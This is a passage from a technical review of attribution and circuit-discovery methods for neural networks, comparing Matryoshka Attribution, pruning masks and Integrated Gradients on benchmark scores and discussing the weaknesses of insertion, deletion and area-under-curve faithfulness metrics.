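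Edge Pruning can find much smaller circuits than ACDC, an earlier search method. On a task called indirect object identification, where a sentence names two people and the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name, Edge Pruning removed 98.8% of the edges. ACDC removed 96.8% for a circuit of similar quality, so it kept more than 2.65 times as many edges. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. Arora and colleagues adapted it to whole components and called the result Node Pruning.

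### One ranking for every size

Matryoshka Attribution has no term for sparsity. It gives each of the n components a score, starting at 0, and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a budget k between 1 and n − 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Draw a pair of contrasting prompts.
3. Find the shift c for which the mask values σ(sᵢ + c) add up to k.
4. Run the model with every component blended according to its mask value.
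5. Change the scores by gradient descent to raise the logit difference.

The third step uses bisection. The sum of the mask values rises with c, so the program tries a shift in the middle of a range, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats. For four components with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the masks are:

| Budget | Shift | Mask values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.89 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 |
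| 2 | −0.50 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.95, 0.87, 0.71, 0.47 |

The masks are nested, as they are in Saliency as a Schedule, which uses the same shifted sigmoid.

The gradient shows what takes the place of the penalty. Let gᵢ be component i's marginal effect on the logit difference. One step of plain gradient descent changes the component's score by

η · mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) · (gᵢ − ḡ)

where η is the step size and ḡ is an average of all the marginal effects, weighted by mᵢ(1 − mᵢ). Under an L1 penalty, a mask value rises if gᵢ is greater than λ. Here the score rises if gᵢ is greater than ḡ, so a component has to beat its competitors instead of a price that someone chose in advance. The factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is largest when the mask value is 0.5, so the biggest changes go to components near the cutoff. Because k changes at every step, the cutoff moves up and down the ranking.

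### The link to Integrated Gradients

Because training starts from equal scores, the first update amounts to a weighted version of Integrated Gradients. The weight of each point on the path from the contrasting prompt's values (t = 0) to the original ones (t = 1) is the probability of drawing the budget k = tn, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is t(1 − t). When every budget is equally likely, the weight is

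6t(1 − t)

where the 6 makes the weights average to 1. If p(k) is proportional to 1/k, which is called log-uniform, the 1/t cancels the t in the slope and leaves

2(1 − t)

The first tenth of the path, where the components keep at most 10% of their original values, gets 2.8% of the weight with uniform budgets, 10% with plain Integrated Gradients and 19% with log-uniform budgets. Log-uniform training therefore starts by favouring components that help when most of the network is patched, which is also the condition under which small circuits are tested.

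This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mostly used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant ε. With a tiny ε, the first step depends only on whether a component's marginal effect is above or below the average, not on how far. With either optimiser, later steps move away from Integrated Gradients because the mask values are no longer equal and each component's effect depends on which others are in the mask.

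### Two ways to score a circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests rankings at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the components. Let D(k) be the average logit difference when the top k components keep their own computation and the others take their replacement values. The rescaled version is

F(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(n) − D(0))

The main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve. Writing pᵢ for the sizes as shares and Fᵢ for the heights of the curve,

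CPR = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) · (Fᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁) / 2

CPR can be greater than 1 because the logit difference between the right and wrong answers can be larger in a circuit than in the whole model. For example, Arora and colleagues tested their method on a photograph of a dog and a cat. A vision transformer gave "basenji", a breed of dog, a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59, a difference of 0.55. They ranked the photograph's 196 patches by their effect on this difference, replacing each patch with its average colour. The dog's face and paws ranked highest, and the cat's face and ears ranked lowest. A mask that shows the dog and hides the cat therefore raises the difference far above 0.55.

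F averaged 5.2 over a logarithmic axis, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.9. With only 2% of the patches, the classifier's top label was already "basenji". This is one photograph, and the method was trained on the quantity that the test measures, so the result mainly shows that the method also runs on images. Like the cat in the photograph, some components of language models favour the wrong answer, and a ranking can raise CPR by putting them last.

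Whether this is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the components that make a model do well on a task, and the benchmark's other score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), to explain everything the model does. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and overshooting counts as an error.

For the Compactness score, which Arora and colleagues added to give small circuits more weight, let A(k) be the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. Then

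Compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (log kₙ − log k₁)

where k₁ and kₙ are the smallest and largest sizes. It can't exceed 1, and a strong preference counts no more than a slight one. To get a feel for the scale, suppose a circuit is wrong on every prompt below a certain size and right on every prompt above it. A Compactness of 0.33 would put that size at 10% of the components, 0.67 at 1%, and 1 at 0.1% or less.

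### Results on components and edges

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution was first on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. It ranked edges and had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task. Almost a year earlier, the best entry had been an ensemble of Edge Pruning and three gradient-based methods, according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025).

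The benchmark has 12 combinations of four models and several tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. These are the average scores on its validation set, where "pruning" means Node Pruning for components and Edge Pruning for edges:

| Method | CPR, components | Compactness, components | CPR, edges | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |
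| DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |

Input times gradient, the simplest of these methods, multiplies the difference between a component's two values by the gradient at the original prompt.

Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead in CPR, but Integrated Gradients nearly ties with it on Compactness for components and clearly beats it for edges. If we assume each circuit switches from wrong to right at a single size, the edge scores correspond to about 0.3% of the edges for Matryoshka Attribution, 0.15% for Integrated Gradients and 2% for Edge Pruning. So the whole-curve method, Matryoshka Attribution, finds smaller circuits than the penalised one, Edge Pruning, but Integrated Gradients finds the smallest edge circuits despite its much lower CPR.

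The lead in CPR is unlikely to be luck. On the benchmark's public test set, Matryoshka Attribution beat every gradient and single-mask method for components on all 12 combinations. Three training runs with different random seeds averaged 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Some individual results varied much more. For Llama on a set of hard science questions, the reported run scored 2.99, but the three runs averaged 2.50.

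When Arora and colleagues stopped the gradient from passing through the shift c, which removes the comparison with ḡ, CPR for components fell from 2.06 to 1.39 and Compactness from 0.48 to 0.31. Competition between components therefore has much of the effect that a penalty would otherwise have. Using strictly binary masks with a straight-through gradient lowered CPR for components only slightly, to 1.96, and raised it for edges from 6.59 to 6.88. Adding Gumbel noise to the binary masks, as Ra-NEM does, lowered CPR for components to about 1.6.

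### A penalised mask for every size

The table puts the penalised methods at a disadvantage, because their masks were trained for one size but evaluated at all ten. Arora and colleagues found that a stronger preference for sparsity raised Compactness but lowered CPR. No setting they tried matched Matryoshka Attribution on Compactness.

They therefore also trained each penalised method at a range of sparsities, with six to nine masks per task. For each of the benchmark's ten sizes, they used a mask no larger than that size, and gave a score of 0 if none was small enough. This took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution, which needs only 500 training steps for components, compared with 3,000 for a single penalised mask.

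The sweep improved the scores of both DBM and Node Pruning, but Matryoshka Attribution stayed ahead. On the test set, DBM's CPR gap to Matryoshka Attribution fell from 0.59 to 0.21, and Node Pruning's fell from 0.44 to 0.21. DBM still scored lower than Matryoshka Attribution on all 12 combinations, and Node Pruning did on 10.

This is a much fairer comparison than the one between NEMt and Ra-NEM, and the result is slightly surprising. Perfect searches at every size could never do worse than a ranking, so either the searches missed the best masks or the sizes were too far apart. With so few masks, the one chosen for a given size may be smaller than that size allows, whereas a ranking always uses the full allowance. A denser sweep might close some of the remaining gap, but it would take even more computation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a whole-curve objective takes less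 computation to get good masks at every size, but weaker evidence that a penalty leads to worse masks at any particular size.

The sweep also shows how much is lost by ranking components, which forces smaller masks to be nested inside larger ones. For each pair of masks from the same method and task, Arora and colleagues measured the share of the smaller mask's components that also appeared in the larger one. This share averaged 97% for DBM and 90% for Node Pruning, although neither method requires nesting. Gu and colleagues' masks of image regions overlapped far less.

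Those percentages need a correction for chance, which Arora and colleagues don't report. If the larger mask keeps 80% of all components, it will contain about 80% of the components in a random smaller mask. Node Pruning's lowest average, 80% for Llama on multiple-choice questions, may therefore reflect little real nesting. DBM's figures are more convincing because they are at least 90% on every task. For these components, a single ranking probably loses little by forcing the masks to be nested.

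### Smaller parts and smaller budgets

Integrated Gradients becomes a stronger rival when the parts are finer. Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate score for each word position, on four grammar tasks and four arithmetic tasks. They also ranked features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the output of an MLP block into a larger number of more specific signals. These are averages over the eight tasks:

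| Method | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons | CPR, features | Compactness, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, uniform budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka, log-uniform budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 | 3.73 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Input times gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| Node Pruning | 2.85 | 0.19 | 1.74 | 0.20 |

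With uniform budgets, Matryoshka Attribution has four to five times the CPR of Integrated Gradients but lower Compactness. Log-uniform budgets raise its Compactness just above that of Integrated Gradients but reduce its CPR by more than a third. The Compactness lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to mean much without repeated runs, so the two methods are best treated as tied on that measure.

DBM and Node Pruning have higher CPR than input times gradient here but much lower Compactness. Arora and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of penalised masks trained at a single sparsity. The pattern holds for neurons and features, but in their results for whole components, input times gradient has the lower Compactness, 0.15 to 0.31 below DBM's.

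For edges, the effect of switching from uniform to log-uniform budgets depends on the optimiser. With Adam, the switch raised Compactness from 0.83 to 0.92 and lowered CPR from 6.59 to 6.29. With plain gradient descent, it raised Compactness only from 0.93 to 0.94 and lowered CPR from 6.36 to 5.89. Someone who wants small circuits could therefore change the optimiser instead of the budgets.

Most of the Compactness seems to come without any real training. Arora and colleagues tested a version without learning, which presumably adds up the first-step gradients but never uses them to change the mask. Its Compactness was 0.47 for components and 0.60 for neurons, the same as for Integrated Gradients and close to the best trained versions. Training raised CPR for components from 1.33 to 2.06. Learning how components work together greatly increases how strongly a circuit's output favors the right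 answer, but hardly reduces the number of components needed to produce that answer.

The results were different in a test with known neurons. Feucht and colleagues had already used causal interventions to identify important neurons in one layer of Llama for the four arithmetic tasks. When ε was raised from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons very highly and matched or beat Integrated Gradients. With ε = 10⁻⁸, neither it nor the penalised masks found them more often than a random ranking would. Yet DBM's average CPR on these four tasks was 3.5, about three times that of Integrated Gradients, so a high CPR is possible without the neurons that the interventions identified.

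### How much of the lead is overshoot

The training loss has a large effect on CPR. On ten tasks, Arora and colleagues compared training for a large logit difference with training to reproduce the full model's output probabilities. Average CPR was 1.67 with the logit-difference loss and 0.98 with the other, but Compactness was 0.52 with both. Rewarding a larger logit difference increased the circuits' margin in favor of the right answer, but it did not make the circuits that answer correctly any smaller.

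Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, examined the same issue a month after Matryoshka Attribution appeared. They split the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1, and found that most of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage in CPR lay above 1. They also compared its published circuits with a single untuned run of their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's 12 combinations. Summed over those combinations, 1 − CMD, which penalises overshooting, was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, out of a possible 12.

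JuntaLearner draws sets of a fixed size, which starts large and shrinks during training, and ends with a ranking. It has no area penalty either, so this comparison doesn't test a ranking against an area penalty.

Matryoshka Attribution keeps some of its lead when overshoot earns no credit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also capped the curves at 1 and averaged them on a logarithmic axis, so that small circuits counted for more. On the benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution then scored higher than JuntaLearner because its curve rose earlier. In a separate test on attention heads, with 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.58 by this measure, compared with 0.59 for JuntaLearner's default settings and 0.48 for the better of two versions of Integrated Gradients.

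## Does a high curve score prove that a mask is compact and faithful?

Matryoshka Attribution scores worse than JuntaLearner on one summary of the benchmark's faithfulness curves and better on another summary of the same curves. The area under a curve is an average over mask sizes, so very different masks can produce the same value.

Suppose the curve is a step, with the output at 0 until the mask reaches area a and at 1 from there on. The area under this curve is 1 − a, so a method that needs 4% of the photograph scores 0.96, and one that needs 2% scores 0.98. Halving the mask raises the score by only 0.02, as much as shrinking it from 52% to 50%.

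On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, the same step scores

log(1/a) / log(1000)

which is 0.47 for 4% and 0.57 for 2%. Halving the mask now gains 0.10, and shrinking it from 52% to 50% gains less than 0.01. A logarithmic axis is therefore better for comparing small masks, but the researcher has to choose where it starts. If it starts at 1%, halving the mask gains 0.15 instead of 0.10.

The area also combines a mask's size with how much of the output it preserves. An output that jumps to 1 at 20% of the photograph gives an area of 0.80, and so does one that jumps to 0.82 at 2% and stays there. A reader would prefer the 2% mask only if 80% of the output were enough.

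### Flat tails

Real curves often rise quickly and then stay nearly level, so most of the area under them comes from sizes at which the methods hardly differ. De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) report a clear case in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*. A few-shot segmentation network receives a few example photographs with an object outlined, then outlines the same kind of object in a new photograph. The researchers ranked the pixels of the examples, restored them in that order, and measured the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one.

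The table gives results for two networks, DCAMA and SANSA, with five examples each. "Overlap lost" is the drop in overlap when the network is shown only the highest-ranked 1% or 5% of the example pixels instead of all of them. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Network and method | Area under insertion curve | Overlap lost at 1% | Overlap lost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAMA, AffEx | 54.9 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
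| DCAMA, XRAI | 54.5 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| DCAMA, LIME | 53.2 | 30.6 | 14.6 |
| DCAMA, random order | 47.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| SANSA, AffEx | 74.6 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| SANSA, XRAI | 74.8 | 21.2 | 3.8 |

On DCAMA, the areas under the curve for AffEx and XRAI differ by only 0.4 points, but XRAI loses 11 points more than AffEx at 1%. On SANSA, XRAI has a slightly larger area, but AffEx preserves more of the overlap at both small sizes.

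On DCAMA and another network, the best method's curve reached 90% of its plateau with 1.0% to 6.2% of the pixels. After that, the overlap mostly fluctuated at random, by about as much as the methods differed from each other. De Marinis and colleagues therefore didn't mark a winner in their table of areas.

AffEx is their own method, and they chose 1% and 5% after looking at the shape of the curves. But the ranking of the methods was stable across the early part of the curve, so choosing those two points probably didn't determine the result. Testing one size also takes only two runs of the network, compared with 75 for one of their full curves.

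### Does insertion favour larger masks?

A flat tail makes small masks hard to tell apart. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) makes the stronger claim that insertion AUC favours larger masks when the mask values are close to 0 or 1. The paper explains video classifiers with two masks, one over pixels and one over frames. Its proof compares a smaller mask, with area a₁, to a larger one, with area a₂, that ranks the pixels in the same order. The larger mask contains the smaller one plus the next pixels in the order. The pixels outside a mask all have mask value 0, so a fixed rule determines their order.

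The proof assumes that both masks meet three conditions:

1. Adding pixels in the mask's order never lowers the output.
2. Inside the mask, each new pixel helps no more than the one before it.
3. Pixels outside the mask add nothing until the whole clip is back, when the output jumps to its original value.

It also assumes that the larger mask's curve rises between a₁ and a₂ with a slope of at least σ. Over that stretch, the smaller mask's curve is flat by condition 3. The gap between them contains a triangle with base a₂ − a₁ and height σ(a₂ − a₁), so the larger mask's AUC is higher by at least

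½ · σ · (a₂ − a₁)²

With areas of 10% and 30% and a slope of 1, the advantage is at least 0.02.

These assumptions nearly contradict each other. Just before the whole clip is restored, the two procedures have normally restored the same pixels, so the classifier must give the same output for both. But condition 3 requires the smaller mask's output to stay on a lower plateau than the larger mask's. The assumptions can all hold only if the last pixel restored under the smaller mask is one of the larger mask's extra pixels.

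An insertion curve depends only on the order of the pixels, so two masks that order every pixel identically get the same score, whatever their sizes. The larger mask gains an advantage when it includes useful pixels that the smaller mask leaves tied at 0, because the order of tied pixels is arbitrary. NEMt's masks were at the same disadvantage as the smaller mask when compared with Ra-NEM's rankings.

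Vasu and colleagues prove that the extra pixels don't affect the deletion AUC if removing the smaller mask already lowers the output to its floor. Similarly, the extra pixels wouldn't affect the insertion AUC if the smaller mask already restored the output to its ceiling. The proofs find a difference between the two tests partly because they assume that the extra pixels help in insertion but are superfluous in deletion.

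Their experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these conditions. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed share of the marked positions from a gradient-based ranking and choosing the rest at random, then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip.

| Share taken from the ranking | Insertion at 5% | Insertion at 60% | Deletion at 5% | Deletion at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
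| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Across all five shares tested, insertion rose by 16 to 61% and deletion fell by 9 to 12%. Since a lower deletion score is better, larger masks did better on both scores, but more so on insertion.

For real masks, size alone doesn't determine the insertion score. On EPIC-Kitchens videos with the TSM classifier, Vasu and colleagues' pixel masks covered 10% of the clip and had an insertion AUC of 0.44. STEP's masks covered 66% and scored 0.57, but a video version of the fixed-area masks from 2019 covered 50% and scored only 0.41. Vasu and colleagues' masks had the best deletion score of the three, 0.10, so the researchers' argument for trusting deletion over insertion also favours their own method.

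A mask can also score well on deletion, which tests whether the selected frames are necessary, even when those frames are far from sufficient. On Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of simple actions, their frame masks had a deletion AUC of 0.11 with TSM, far better than the next-best method's 0.39. The masks kept about 22% of the frames, but given only those frames, TSM produced its original label for just 13% of the clips.

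### Good scores without looking at the network

A map can do well on these curves even if it contains no information about the network. De Marinis and colleagues included a baseline that adds a little noise to a hand-drawn outline of the object in each example. On DCAMA with photographs from the Pascal collection, its insertion area minus its deletion area was 51.3, slightly better than AffEx (50.5) and far better than Integrated Gradients (2.2). The baseline's high score is less surprising given that the network receives the same outlines as part of its input.

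Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared an edge detector with four attribution methods on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each photograph and recorded the average fall in the classifier's output. With a good map, the output should fall quickly when the pixels ranked most relevant are replaced first, and stay high when those ranked least relevant are replaced first.

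When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the earlier ones. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

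The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches with the average colour removes little that the classifier can use.

Removing pixels from least to most relevant produces the same images as an insertion test with the same replacement value, in reverse order. Tomsett and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the pixels, so they compared the start of the deletion curve with the end of the insertion curve, which is often flat. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how few pixels they removed.

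Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value they found was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which the tests ranked more consistently than the real methods. A method with the best average over 10,000 photographs may therefore still give a poor map for a particular one. They tested only one small classifier, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as an estimate of how often it does.

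### Replacement values decide the winner

In a much larger comparison, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025, *Back to the Baseline*) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, using 11 replacement values that included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value. They saw the same instability with a vision transformer.

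The problem arises even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.2 and 0.9. Replacing each feature with zero changes the output by 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, so the second feature matters more. The first matters more if we instead add random noise with an average of 0.5 to each feature, because the output then changes by 1.5 and 0.5 on average. Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, gradient times input is among the best methods under zero replacement, and plain saliency, which ignores the feature's value, is among the best under added noise.

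Both answers are valid because the two replacements measure different things about the model. It is a mistake to report either as the model's general dependence on its features. Ra-NEM kept its lead over RISE and Integrated Gradients whichever replacement value Møller and colleagues used, but this result covers only three methods, far fewer than 15.

### Images unlike the training data

Picard and colleagues found that the insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking in their tests, but they don't trust it either. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and few classifiers have trained on anything like it. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, while most of the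 deletion score came from images close to the training data.

They suggest that insertion favours whichever method gets the image out of this unfamiliar range in the fewest steps, and that this is why its ranking depends so little on the replacement value.

When the output falls on an unfamiliar image, the classifier may have lost evidence it needed, or it may be responding unpredictably because the image is unlike those it trained on. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. According to Picard and colleagues, Hase, Xie and Bansal added in 2021 that the response to such an image depends partly on the network's random starting weights. Carter and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since their tiny masks worked well for one ResNet18 and poorly for another with the same design and training data.

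Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called ROAR, computes a map for every training photograph, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network from the same starting weights on the altered photographs. If accuracy falls sharply, the replaced pixels carried information about the label. Retraining makes the altered photographs familiar, but the test now measures a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by the face alone, and a correct map ranks the face first. Once the faces are replaced, the new network can learn to use the torso instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a poor score.

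ROAR can't judge an individual map either, because it measures accuracy over a whole dataset. It also requires repeated training, which takes a lot of computation. Like Carter and colleagues' retraining test, it is vulnerable to encoding.

Better infilling avoids retraining. The ROAD test, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates removed pixels from their surroundings. A generative model can instead paint in a plausible background, but Picard and colleagues show that this can penalise a correct map. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but when the deletion test removes it, the generative model paints in more snow to match the scene. The classifier's output stays high, so the map gets a bad score. When the test later removes the dog, the generative model covers it with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

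They conclude that the replacement should depend on the classifier but not on the photograph. To make one, they search for an image that brings the values entering the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the overall mix of coarse and fine detail found in real photographs. Such an image gives the classifier almost no evidence for any label. By their measures, it balances removing information against staying close to the training data better than the usual replacements do. The search may not find the best such image, though, and a better balance doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

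### Optimising the measure

Once researchers agree on a score for judging explanations, they can also use it to define one, by searching for the explanation that scores highest. Zhou and Shah call this a duality between definition and evaluation. If the score really measures quality, they ask, why use LIME or any other method that doesn't maximise it?

Some methods pass a test by construction. Sarpong and Commey describe a test that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input. Integrated Gradients guarantees this sum, so passing the test is no evidence of its quality. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on a deletion test when both measure how the prediction changes as a feature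 is set to zero. This is certain only for the first feature removed, because zeroing features one at a time doesn't reveal their combined effect.

Other methods optimize objectives that are similar but not identical to the evaluation metric. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions with a greedy search whose objective combines four terms, one of which is the model's confidence in its prediction. It reports average gains of 36.3% on insertion and 39.6% on deletion. An insertion score averages a quantity very similar to the confidence term, so the insertion gain shows that the search works but is weaker evidence that the maps are more faithful in any other sense.

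Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, change the classifier instead of the explanation. They fine-tune it so that the maps from an existing method, such as LIME or Grad-CAM, get better scores. The training loss has four parts:

classification loss + λ₁ · insertion loss + λ₂ · deletion loss + λ₃ · (sum of squared attribution scores)

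The last term only keeps the attribution scores from growing without limit. A sigmoid replaces the hard cut between kept and removed pixels to make the insertion and deletion losses differentiable, as in Saliency as a Schedule.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with Grad-CAM, this improved both insertion and deletion scores for 57.8% of photographs, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores got worse for 6.9% of photographs, compared with 11.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier could keep about the same accuracy if Yoshikawa and Iwata gave accuracy enough weight when choosing the settings.

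This is reasonable for someone who will use the new classifier, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to audit the old one, because Grad-CAM is no better at explaining it than before. Part of the improvement may also come from fine-tuning, which trains the classifier on many partly masked images. Yoshikawa and Iwata count this as an advantage, and it does address the objection that masked images are unlike the training data. But a classifier that handles missing pixels well may get a higher insertion score for almost any map, including a random one, so each classifier needs its own random baseline.

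### The case for training on the curve

Møller and colleagues defend optimising the curve directly. Many explanation methods look for a good trade-off between a mask's size and the output it preserves, and the ideal insertion curve has the highest possible output at every size. If a researcher wants an explanation to make this trade-off well, maximising the curve is the right approach.

The defence is sound, but it supports only a narrow claim. A ranking trained with blur gives the order for restoring pixels to a blurred photograph that recovers the classifier's output fastest. We can't tell from a higher score on the same curve whether the classifier relied on those pixels in the intact photograph.

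Møller and colleagues also argue that training with random sizes and three kinds of replacement value makes Ra-NEM less likely to exploit the details of one test. That is probably true, but when they varied the replacement value in testing, they used the same three kinds. A replacement value not used in training would have been a stricter check.

Measures not used in training can show how much of a lead is specific to the training measure. For example, AHA's lead over TIS nearly vanished on ROAD. Yoshikawa and Iwata used a test called sensitivity-n. They removed four random squares of a photograph at a time and correlated the squares' total attribution with the fall in the classifier's confidence. Their fine-tuned classifiers did better on this test too, on both sets of photographs. But sensitivity-n also removes pixels, so it has the same problem of unfamiliar images as the measures they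 trained on.

### Tests with a known answer

Tests whose right answer is known in advance avoid much of this circularity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 minimal pairs, or pairs of texts that differ by one small edit. The edit determines which features of a sparse autoencoder should matter, and the paper tests whether an attribution method ranks those features above randomly chosen ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

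SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it removed something. The model's output moved in the expected direction for only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals, so the ground truth was imperfect. SHAP doesn't train on a curve, so the result is only weak evidence about whole-curve objectives, but it suggests that success with one kind of edit may not carry over to the other.

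The known neurons in Llama provide a more direct check on the methods compared here. Methods with a high CPR did not always find the right neurons.

However, known answers often require artificial cases. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build images with known correct maps, but they could do it only with very simple models, and the results didn't match those from a more complex model.

### A fairer comparison

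Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures and any disagreements between them, since no single measure is authoritative. For penalised masks and rankings, the most useful numbers would be the outputs at a few small sizes, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the pixels. At each size, every method should keep exactly the same number of pixels, and the penalised method should have its own search, as in the sweep over language-model components.

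At each size, the comparison should test both keeping and removing the selected pixels, because Vasu and colleagues' frame masks passed one test and failed the other. It should also use at least three replacement values, including one that neither method used in training. Four sizes, two tests and three replacement values require 24 classifier runs per photograph, about a third of the 75 that De Marinis and colleagues needed for a single curve. The full insertion and deletion curves are still worth reporting for readers who want a ranking of all the pixels.

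At least one further measure should be independent of both training losses, preferably a test with a planted feature, such as the white circle that Schinagl and colleagues added to photographs of sunglasses. The same table should include scores for a random order and an edge detector. If an edge detector does as well as an attribution method, the method's score is not evidence that its maps reflect the classifier.
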